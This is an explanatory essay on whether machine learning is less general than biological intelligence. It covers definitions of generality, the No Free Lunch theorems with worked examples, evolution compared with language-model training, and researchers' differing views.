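# Do training scope and learning signals make machine learning less general than biological intelligence?

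## What it means for an intelligence to be general

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Humans seem to be very general. The same eighteen-year-old could train as a plumber, take up chess or go to medical school, although natural selection, which shaped her brain, never favoured her ancestors for skill at any of these. Natural selection involved no set list of tasks; genes spread when the individuals carrying them left more offspring than others. Developers, by contrast, choose the data a machine learning program learns from, the tasks it practises and the score used to correct it during training. This difference raises the question of whether such a program lacks something the eighteen-year-old has, and whether its abilities must be limited to roughly what its developers chose to train.

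Whether machine learning is less general than biological intelligence depends on what "general" means. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual reason for calling human intelligence general is circular. People say it can turn to "any" task, such as medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess, but all of these are things humans do. A list of things cats do would show in the same way that cats are general. To avoid this circularity, we have to describe a learner as general over a particular range of tasks, and name that range each time.

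### General over which tasks?

The widest range of tasks contains every task that mathematics allows. A task here is any rule that fixes the right answers, even one without a pattern. For example, a coin toss could decide whether the right answer is yes or no for each of the million or so strings of twenty zeros and ones. Someone who memorised the answers for half the strings would do no better than chance on the other half. Nearly all mathematically possible tasks are like this, and the No Free Lunch theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged uniformly over every such possible task.

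The tasks that arise in our world are a tiny part of all possible tasks, because the world has regularities: objects persist, and tomorrow's mail resembles today's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) uses "universality" to mean competence at anything one could practically tackle in our universe, which he distinguishes from competence at any task whatever. Unaided people cannot do some of the world's tasks. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, lists examples that software could already do, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes.

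Another set of tasks consists of those people do or could take up, such as plumbing, chess and medicine. It includes nearly everything that employers pay for and examiners test. A machine could do all of these tasks and still be far from universal. It could also, in principle, do more of the world's tasks than people can while failing at some human ones.

### Doing a task and learning it

A surgeon can take out an appendix today, while a bright school-leaver would need years to learn how. Which of them has the more general mind depends on whether generality means current ability or the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007) raise a similar puzzle about an adult and a child in *Universal Intelligence*. They argue that solving a hard problem at once shows experience more than intelligence, and that solving it eventually may show very little, because someone who tries enough solutions will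 find one. They therefore look at how fast a learner adapts. Goldfeder and colleagues divide definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same way, into those about what a system can do out of the box and those about what it can learn to do.

People look most general when judged by what they can learn. The eighteen-year-old can't yet do any of the three trades, and nobody masters more than a few in a lifetime. Some fields are beyond most people. For example, Yampolskiy notes that only a tiny minority can do research in quantum physics. A large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text, can answer questions about all three trades without further training. That doesn't show whether it could learn a fourth trade that its training didn't cover. A fair comparison would judge both the person and the model by what they can do now, or both by what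 they could learn.

### Two measures

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent, human or machine. They went through experts' definitions of intelligence and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the history so far (observations, rewards and the agent's own actions) and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
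- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward. A game of chess will do, or a game of guessing coin tosses for money.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
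- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has almost none. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that scores higher. It keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the action that looks best nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. They do not know how a person would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they allow that some learning algorithms might come close to us. Doing well across all computable environments is much harder than doing well at human tasks,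 and humans are not guaranteed to manage it.

Legg and Hutter cannot weight infinitely many environments equally, so they give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data should be preferred. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, although there is a polynomial that fits the four numbers perfectly and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that criticism is right, $\Upsilon$ still measures something, but this justification for giving simple environments the most weight fails. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest program, because $K$ does, and changing the language can change how agents rank. Nor can anyone compute $K$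 exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate $\Upsilon$ in practice, and they concede that building a test from it is not straightforward.

Chollet has a different complaint. Skill, he argues, is something developers can buy, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers would earn a high $\Upsilon$, and Legg and Hutter accept this, since they care only about how well an agent performs. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over some stated scope of tasks. For each task the core of his formula is a fraction:

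$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. Chollet measures the other three quantities against the shortest program that reaches this level. Priors are the share of that program already present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information that training supplies, also as a share of the program. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. The full formula averages the fraction formed from these quantities over the courses of training that lead to success, weighted by their probability, and then over the tasks in the scope, weighted by how much one values each task.

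Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, each with generalisation difficulty 0.5 and priors 0.1, but the first needed experience of 0.1 and the second 0.7. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the first and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the second. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent on that task, a difference that a test of final skill alone would miss. The giant table of answers scores zero because it already contains every answer, which leaves no generalisation difficulty.

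Someone has to choose the scope, and Chollet chooses human tasks. He thinks an absolute scale makes no sense, and he describes human cognition as 'only "general" in a limited sense'. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. People solve it almost perfectly when there are only a few points on a flat map. But they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules when asked to find the longest route instead.

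His formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on shortest programs. He designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for practical testing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### What shapes a learner: the case of a spam filter

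Suppose a company trains a filter on 50,000 emails that its staff have marked as spam or not spam. The **training scope** is the range of tasks, data and environments on which a learner trains. Here it is one company's mail and one question about each message. The **learning signal** is the quantity used to determine how the learner changes. Here it is the error, and training adjusts the filter a little whenever its guess differs from the staff's mark. The emails also contain facts about who owes money and which project is late, but if a message's mark does not depend on these facts, the filter gets no signal to learn them. If the developers had instead trained a program to predict each next word in the same emails, it would have had to learn something about invoices.

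Now suppose that every spam message in the collection contains the word "free" and comes from a stranger, and that no other message has either feature. A filter that blocks messages containing "free" and a filter that blocks messages from strangers would both fit the collection perfectly. If a colleague then emails to ask whether you are free on Thursday, the first filter would block the message and the second would let it through, and nothing in the 50,000 emails shows which is right. A learner's **inductive bias** is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data.

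**Transfer** is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. If the company moves its filter to scam text messages, and the filter needs fewer examples than an untrained one would, the training on email has transferred. That training will not transfer to chess. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) gives the example of a network that first learns to classify animals such as elephants and giraffes and then serves as the starting point for a network that classifies trees or cars.

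### Evolution, a lifetime and the training of a language model

On Zador's account, an animal's abilities come from two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which he likens to a reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring. The inner loop is learning within one life. The individual inherits the results of evolution through the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion letters and holds at most about a gigabyte. A human brain has some $10^{14}$ connections, and it takes about 37 bits to name the target of each, so a full wiring diagram would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, around six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The genome must therefore carry rules for wiring a brain, and experience supplies much of the detail. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

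This partly explains how the plumber can do a job that evolution never selected for. Natural selection favoured brains that learn, and plumbing is one of the things such brains can learn. How wide a range of things they can learn is an empirical question.

Developers also train language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail. The team first trained its largest model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, which is called pre-training. It then continued with about 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens, which is called mid-training. The learning signal in both stages is prediction error. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for outcomes and isn't given examples of the right answer. The team trained a separate version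 of the model in each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, using an automatic verifier to score the results. It then merged the five versions into one and trained that model on demonstrations of the behaviour the team wanted.

Other developers order the stages differently. *Controllable AI* (2026) puts demonstrations before reinforcement learning and notes that the reward can reflect human preferences as well as automatic checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the reward stage cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, so either way it depends on the training that came before it.

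Next-word prediction seems only partly like evolution, and reinforcement learning may not be the closest match to learning within a lifetime. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, calls pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict the next word, "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, whereas pre-training fills a network with facts. Karpathy agreed that this was fair, but answered that pre-training does both, because the network also acquires circuits that let it pick up a new pattern from the text in front of it without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Picking up patterns this way may be closer to lifetime learning than reinforcement learning is.

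The comparison is loose in other places too. Pre-training passes all of a network's weights to the next stage, whereas a genome could carry only a small fraction of that information. Zador's reward-like process is the outer loop, but in a language model the rewards come late in training. People learn throughout their lives, while a language model's weights are normally fixed once its developers release it. Pre-training text is mostly written by people who had already done their own lifetime learning, or by models trained on such writing. A corpus that covers much of the web includes text about plumbing, chess and medicine. Developers choose the corpus, but they do not choose its contents task by task, as the makers of a spam filter do, so one cannot simply assume that a language model's training scope is narrow.

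### Four positions

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, hold that no intelligence is general, not even ours, so machines cannot lack a generality that people have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees with LeCun and argues that a single learner can be general enough for our world, given sufficient time, memory and data. Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that natural selection produces broader minds than developers do, because an animal faces many tasks and can die if it fails at any of them, while a language model survives its failures. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of a fourth position, that the learning signal limits generality. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he explains that he wants agents to learn continually from their own experience rather than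 from people.

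## What the No Free Lunch theorems prove

No learner can be general over every mathematically possible task. David Wolpert proved this in the 1990s for learning from labelled examples, and he and William Macready proved a similar result for search by trial and error. Both results apply to brains as well as programs. Wolpert and his critics disagree about how much the results matter for a learner that encounters only some of the possible tasks.

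### Learning from labelled examples

Take a learner that sees some inputs with their correct labels, as the spam filter did, and then has to label inputs it hasn't seen. The target function is the rule that gives the correct label for every input. Wolpert counts only the learner's errors on inputs outside the training set, because a learner that had merely memorised its examples would get all of those right. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, "as many" target functions on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does. The count is a weighted one, in which a big win is worth more than a narrow one. A later paper, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021), has the result in a compact form:

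$$\sum_f P(c \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f P(c \mid f, m, B)$$

- $f$ is a target function, and the sum runs over all possible ones.
- $m$ is the number of training examples.
- $A$ and $B$ are any two learning algorithms, meaning rules that turn a training set into a guess at $f$.
- $c$ is the error on inputs outside the training set.
- $P(c \mid f, m, A)$ is the probability that algorithm $A$ ends up with error $c$ if the truth is $f$ and it has seen $m$ examples. It is a probability because chance decides which examples the learner sees.

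*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) presents a simple version of the theorem that requires only counting. A learner faces $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, and has seen the labels of $m$ inputs.

1. A function gives each of the $n$ inputs one of $k$ labels, so there are $k^n$ functions.
2. The training examples fix $m$ labels and leave the other $n-m$ open, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data.
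3. Pick an input the learner hasn't seen, and pick a label for it. Fixing that label leaves $n-m-1$ labels open, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions have that label there.

Because the number in step 3 is the same for every label, any prediction is right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit the learner's data. Cleverer use of the data can't help, since all these functions would have produced the same data. This holds for any training set and any unseen input, so every algorithm has the same average error, $1 - 1/k$.

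*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example about predicting whether oatmeal is tasty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for telling which kinds are tasty. Suppose you have tried every kind except the two hot, bright ones, and none was tasty. Four rules still fit these results. The table shows what fraction of the two untried kinds each possible guess gets wrong under each of these four rules.

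| Which untried kinds are really tasty | Guess: neither | Guess: only the odourless one | Guess: only the smelly one | Guess: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Only the odourless one | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Only the smelly one | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

On this average, guessing "neither" is no better than guessing "both", even though most of us would guess "neither" after six bad bowls. The six bowls could have come out in 64 ways, and each way leaves a table like this one. Together, the 64 tables cover all 256 rules.

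Ebtekar and colleagues use a larger example to show where our preference for some guesses comes from. There are 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner finds out that input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. What is the label of 0? Almost anyone would say 0. But $19^{16}$ functions fit the three examples, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible labels for 0 has about 15 quintillion of them behind it. One of these functions is $f_1(x) = x$. Another is

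$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

where "mod 19" means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ agrees with $f_1$ on everything the learner has seen. At 0 the product is −352, and $f_2$ gives the label 9.

Restricting a learner to a small family of functions reduces the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the data by luck, but learning theory doesn't specify which small family contains the true function. There are 130,321 cubic formulas of the same kind as $f_2$, and a family that size will usually contain one that fits three points by luck. There are only 361 straight-line formulas $a_1x + a_0$, so a good fit from one of them is less likely to be luck. However, $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the formulas $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. This family is rigged, because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from $f_2$. But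 if $f_2$ were the true function, a learner restricted to the rigged family would do well and a learner restricted to straight lines would do badly. Choosing the simplest formula isn't a safe rule either. The function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

So the preference for $f_1$ is an inductive bias that the learner had before it saw the three examples.

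### Search

Natural selection doesn't work from labelled examples. It looks more like a search through possible organisms. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the matching theorem for search, and it covers evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection. Imagine a finite set $X$ of candidate solutions, each with a cost from a finite set $Y$. The searcher can look up the cost of one candidate at a time, and uses the costs found so far to choose which candidate to try next. For any two search algorithms,

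$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

- $f$ is a cost function, which gives every candidate in $X$ a cost in $Y$. The sum runs over all $|Y|^{|X|}$ of them, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the sizes of the two sets.
- $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the algorithms, meaning rules for choosing the next untried candidate.
- $m$ is the number of different candidates tried.
- $d_m^y$ is the list of the $m$ costs found, in the order in which the search found them.
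- $P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1)$ is the probability that $a_1$ finds exactly that list when the cost function is $f$. For an algorithm that leaves nothing to chance, it is either 0 or 1.

For such an algorithm, each side counts the cost functions on which the search produces a given list of costs. Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem one step at a time. Whichever candidate an algorithm tries first, equally many cost functions give it each possible cost. That cost may determine which candidate the algorithm tries next, but the functions consistent with it are split evenly over the possible costs of any untried candidate, so the same reasoning applies to the second step. With three candidates and possible costs of 0 and 1, there are eight cost functions. After two tries, any algorithm produces each of the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 on exactly two of them.

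Any score that depends only on the costs found therefore has the same average for every algorithm. If the aim is a low cost, an algorithm that always moves towards lower costs scores the same on average as one that always moves towards higher costs or one that picks candidates at random.

Real problems don't arrive in equal numbers. If problem $f$ turns up with probability $P(f)$, the expected score of an algorithm $a$ is

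$$\sum_f P(f)\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, a]$$

where $\Phi$ is the score and $\mathbb{E}[\Phi \mid f, m, a]$ is its expected value on problem $f$ after $m$ tries. An algorithm does well if it scores highly on the problems that turn up often, which Wolpert and Macready describe as being aligned with them. For example, researchers have put thousands of person-years into the travelling salesman problem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert presumes that this work has produced algorithms aligned with the particular salesman problems that interest those researchers. Nothing in the theorem prevents alignment with a very wide range of problems, as long as other problems pay for it.

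### Relying on what has worked before

Averaged over all target functions, choosing a learning method by cross-validation works no better than choosing the method that cross-validation ranks worst. In cross-validation, developers hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and choose the method with the fewest errors on the part they held back. Wolpert imagines one scientist who does this and another who always chooses the method with the *most* errors. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, so each is a learning algorithm in the sense of the theorem, and the theorem applies to both.

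The oatmeal example shows why. The two methods could be "call every bowl tasty" and "call no bowl tasty". After six bad bowls, the first scientist picks the second method and guesses "neither" for the untried kinds. The second scientist picks the first method and guesses "both". In the table, the columns for these two guesses both average ½.

Wolpert doesn't recommend the second scientist's approach. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which people keep the theories that best predict new experiments. He argues that anyone who trusts it is assuming something about which problems occur in the world. Scientists debate most such assumptions, including the preference for simple hypotheses, but nobody debates this one. Wolpert says nobody has managed to write it down mathematically.

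Learning how to learn needs an inductive bias of its own, so experience alone cannot supply the assumption. Straight lines and smooth curves have served us better than rigged cubics on past problems, but Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that, without a further assumption, this record doesn't favour any function for the next problem. Suppose a learner will meet $N$ problems, each with $n$ inputs and $k$ labels, and already knows the complete target function of the first $m$. If we number the $k^n$ possible target functions, guessing the next problem is also a labelling task, in which the input is the problem's place in the sequence and the label is the number of its target function. Of the $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways the sequence could continue, exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ begin with each possible next function. Even after someone has completely solved 99 problems of the oatmeal kind, each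 of the 256 rules is equally common among the possibilities for problem 100.

Wolpert makes the same point with an example in which Professor Smith's search algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Averaged over all possible outcomes, predicting that Smith will stay ahead is no better than predicting that Jones will now overtake her, even if Jones only ever searches at random.

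### A toy model of evolution

People get much of their inductive bias from evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues test whether billions of years of selection could have built that bias from nothing, using a model in which each creature's genes fix a function from the 19 inputs to the 19 labels. The population is infinite and contains every function in equal proportions, so the model needs no mutation. Each day brings one input $x$, and a creature survives only if it answers $x$. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

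A creature with a random function has a 1 in 19 chance of surviving each day, so after three days one creature in 6,859 is still alive. All the survivors answer correctly on 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day a new input arrives, and 1 in 19 of them survives it, the same rate as on the first day. Selection has not made the survivors any better at answering new inputs, because their functions are exactly those that fit the first three inputs, and equal numbers of those functions give each possible answer to the fourth input.

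The result changes if the starting population is uneven. Suppose one creature in a thousand computes $f_1(x) = x$ and the others have random functions as before. All of the $f_1$ creatures survive the first three days and hardly any of the others do, so the $f_1$ share of the population rises from 0.1% to about 87%. About 88% of the remaining creatures then survive the fourth day. Selection has produced creatures that can handle new inputs, but only because $f_1$ creatures were over-represented at the start.

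Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution did begin with a bias of this kind. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, perhaps even before there was life, so functions that a simple circuit can compute would have been more common than others. They also defend a preference for short programs, in the form of Solomonoff induction, as the right bias in general. The model is very crude, with no reproduction or mutation and only one right answer a day. But it does establish that evolution, which selects for survival and has no list of tasks, needs a bias just as much as a developer who trains on labelled emails.

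### Conditions

The most important condition for the ties is that the average gives every possible problem equal weight. Wolpert and Macready point out that some unequal weightings also produce a tie, for instance when each candidate's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. When every problem in a set counts equally, all search algorithms tie on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the candidates of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set.

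Igel and Toussaint proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that only a negligible fraction of all sets of problems are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two possible costs, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of cost functions are closed. With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. For example, if the candidates are points along a road and the cost is the height of the ground, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would create cliffs that no road crosses.

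This shows that some algorithms can be better than others on realistic problems. It doesn't identify them, so *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* calls the result only a "Free Appetizer". Wolpert and Macready show that algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of weighting problems. Knowing only that the true weighting is uneven is therefore no reason to prefer one algorithm. Someone would have to know how it is uneven and use an algorithm that takes advantage of that.

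The theorem for search also leaves out how much computation an algorithm uses. Wolpert and Macready count only the different candidates an algorithm tries, not its running time, so an algorithm that needs a year to choose each candidate can tie with one that needs a second. Brains and computers both have limited time and energy, so one learner can be far more useful than another for reasons outside the theorem. The count also excludes repeated tries of the same candidate, which many real programs make. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that when such repeats are allowed, the permutation condition fails and the algorithms no longer tie.

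In learning from labelled examples, the tie also depends on how answers are scored. It holds when an answer is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) noted that it can fail under other scores, such as squared error. Suppose the label is 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely, and the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth. Always guessing 0 gives penalties of 0, 1 and 4, which average 5/3. Always guessing 1 gives penalties of 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. The second strategy does better without learning anything, because 1 is the middle value.

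### Exceptions: head-to-head comparisons and self-play

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in their worst defeats. If one beats the other by ten points on a single problem and loses by one point on ten others, someone who wanted to avoid a bad defeat would prefer the first. Wolpert and Macready call such differences minimax distinctions. They constructed a case with three candidates and three costs in which one algorithm beats the other by 2 on some problem but never loses to it by 2. They knew little about how common such cases are. Wolpert later speculated that a distinction of this kind might eventually justify choosing cross-validation over its opposite.

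The second exception is self-play, in which players practise against one another to produce a champion, which then meets an opponent that the designers don't control. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst possible result in that match. They found that some ways of practising are better than others, even when averaged over all possible games.

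Their smallest example has 16 possible games. The champion has two strategies, the opponent has two replies to each, and each of the four pairings pays the champion either ½ or 1. Suppose there is time for two practice matches. One approach is to play strategy 1 against both replies, keep it if it earns 1 both times, and otherwise switch to strategy 2. Another is to play each strategy against one reply and keep one that earned 1, if there is one. The champion's worst-case payoffs over all 16 games add up to 11.5 with the first approach and 11 with the second. The first approach can confirm that strategy 1 earns 1 against both replies, while the second never tests any strategy against both. Ordinary search allows no such advantage because its score depends only on the values the search has found, whereas a champion's score also depends on replies that nobody tried in practice. *A No-free-lunch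 Framework for Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2008) presents another case of the same kind.

Wolpert and Macready conclude that this generally doesn't help evolution, even though species compete with one another. The usual biological models describe populations that grow and shrink, with no champion or final match, and the theorem still holds for them. They say the theorem may fail for some questions, such as which organism is likely to survive the years after a major change to its ecosystem. In that case the changed ecosystem serves as the final opponent.

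### Do the theorems leave learning algorithms unjustified?

Wolpert doesn't think that problems in our world are uniformly distributed, and he grants that some algorithms work better than others in practice. He uses the uniform average to find out what one can say about algorithms without assuming anything about the world, which turns out to be almost nothing. In his view, people have no formal justification for using an algorithm until they can show that it suits their problems.

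Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A uniform average over target functions describes a world in which every unseen label is a fair coin toss, however much data one has seen. Learning is impossible in such a world, so it is neither surprising nor very informative that all algorithms perform equally well there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object that averaging over all possible weightings only moves the unexplained assumption up a level. Wolpert had already rejected a similar charge from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, on the grounds that the theorems contain no assumption about what the world is like. That is true of the mathematics, but the claim that all algorithms are equivalent "on average" depends on the choice of average, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that Wolpert needs to justify his choice.

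Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a weaker conclusion that doesn't rely on an average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So no such algorithm succeeds wherever success is possible, which rules out a learner that is general over every possible task. This would also apply to people if a person's conclusions are a definite function of their experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that such a function might not capture everyday and scientific reasoning, in which case the theorems wouldn't apply to it. They don't argue that this is so, and human reasoning wouldn't be universal just because the theorems didn't apply to it.

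Their main argument is that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone. These algorithms also need a model, which a user has to choose. Take the simplest case, in which the model is a list of candidate rules and the algorithm picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

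$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of rules on the list and $n$ is now the number of training examples. If the company in the spam example had 1,000 candidate filters and its 50,000 emails, the bound would be about 0.008. The filter it chose would on average make at most 0.8 percentage points more errors than the best of the thousand. Picking the filter with the most errors would take it equally close to the worst. A similar bound holds for cross-validation. So relative to a given model, there is a good reason to prefer these methods to their opposites.

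This guarantee is compatible with the methods tying on average because, under most of the possible target functions, the labels follow no pattern that any of the thousand filters could pick up. The best and worst filters would then both be wrong about half the time, so it would hardly matter which one the company chose. The guarantee is useful only if at least one filter on the list is good, and the emails can't ensure that in advance.

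Wolpert has two further objections to guarantees of this type. The first is that they count errors over all inputs, including those in the training set. The second is that they hold the target fixed while averaging over training sets, although the learner knows its training set and doesn't know the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the first by noting that, in practice, leaving out the training inputs often gives nearly the same error. The second is part of a long dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, which the theorems don't settle.

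Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their defence does not justify the choice of model. An earlier inference might support that choice, but it would have needed assumptions too, and justifying those soon leads back to the old philosophical problem of why past experience should be a guide to the future. Their account also works best when someone has written the model down, as with the list of filters. They acknowledge that the method and the model are much harder to tell apart in a deep neural network, and researchers still disagree about why such networks generalise as well as they do.

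## The view that no intelligence is general, including ours

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, doubts that any one system will ever do everything people want from AI. *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes at length from a podcast interview in which Richards gave his reasons. Richards said the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a learner that is good at literally everything, but they cover all possible tasks, including "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people do want done, he predicted, without proof, that developers will have to choose which ones a system favors. He thought a system might be as general as a person, or even somewhat more, but wouldn't fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's last visit. He expected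 separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation, partly because DeepMind's multi-task model Gato had seemed to gain more from training within a domain than across domains.

Richards takes people as proof that fairly general intelligence is possible, but Yann LeCun doesn't think people are general. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objects to calling either humans or machines general, but in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

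### Why we would seem general to ourselves

LeCun says we have this illusion because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. He gets around this with a thought experiment, which Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *Human ≠ AGI*. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information from the eye would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive side by side. The visual cortex mostly combines signals that arrive close together, so LeCun predicts that the child would never see as well as other children. The experiment would be unethical to run, but if he is right, our vision depends on an inductive bias that suits ordinary eyes and fails on an equally regular problem whose inputs are arranged differently.

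LeCun also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. A count like those in the previous section supports him. Suppose a learner has to guess 100 unseen yes-or-no labels. Whatever it guesses, fewer than one in a million of the possible labellings will match at least 75 of its guesses. So each learner does much better than chance on only a tiny share of all possible tasks. But one learner could still be good at every task anyone cares about. Richards recognized this, and Byrnes credits him for it, although they disagree about nearly everything else here.

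Psychologists do measure something they call general intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and *g* is the main factor in that pattern. Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" but exempts *g*, which he describes as a sum of many contributors to the brain's efficiency. But *g* is not evidence against LeCun's view because, as Chollet points out, IQ tests contain only tasks that humans can do.

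Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Under this definition, humans are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no person can. He suggests looking for such a task by estimating how fast people take in information and finding something that would take a person more than 120 years to learn at that speed. His candidates include working out what someone's face looks like from a sample of their DNA. The definition is very strict, and no animal meets it either.

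Unlike LeCun, Yampolskiy thinks a machine could be general in this sense. He says it could avoid the limits set by the No Free Lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. This is mistaken, because the theorems also cover rules for choosing among algorithms, such as cross-validation.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, ask whether the man many regard as the greatest chess player in history is good at chess. They answer that he is good compared with other people. Computers play much better, and they say that writing a program that does so is not particularly difficult. LeCun often says that a $30 gadget will beat you. Playing well means searching a tree of possible moves and replies, and he thinks human brains are too slow and have too little memory to do this properly.

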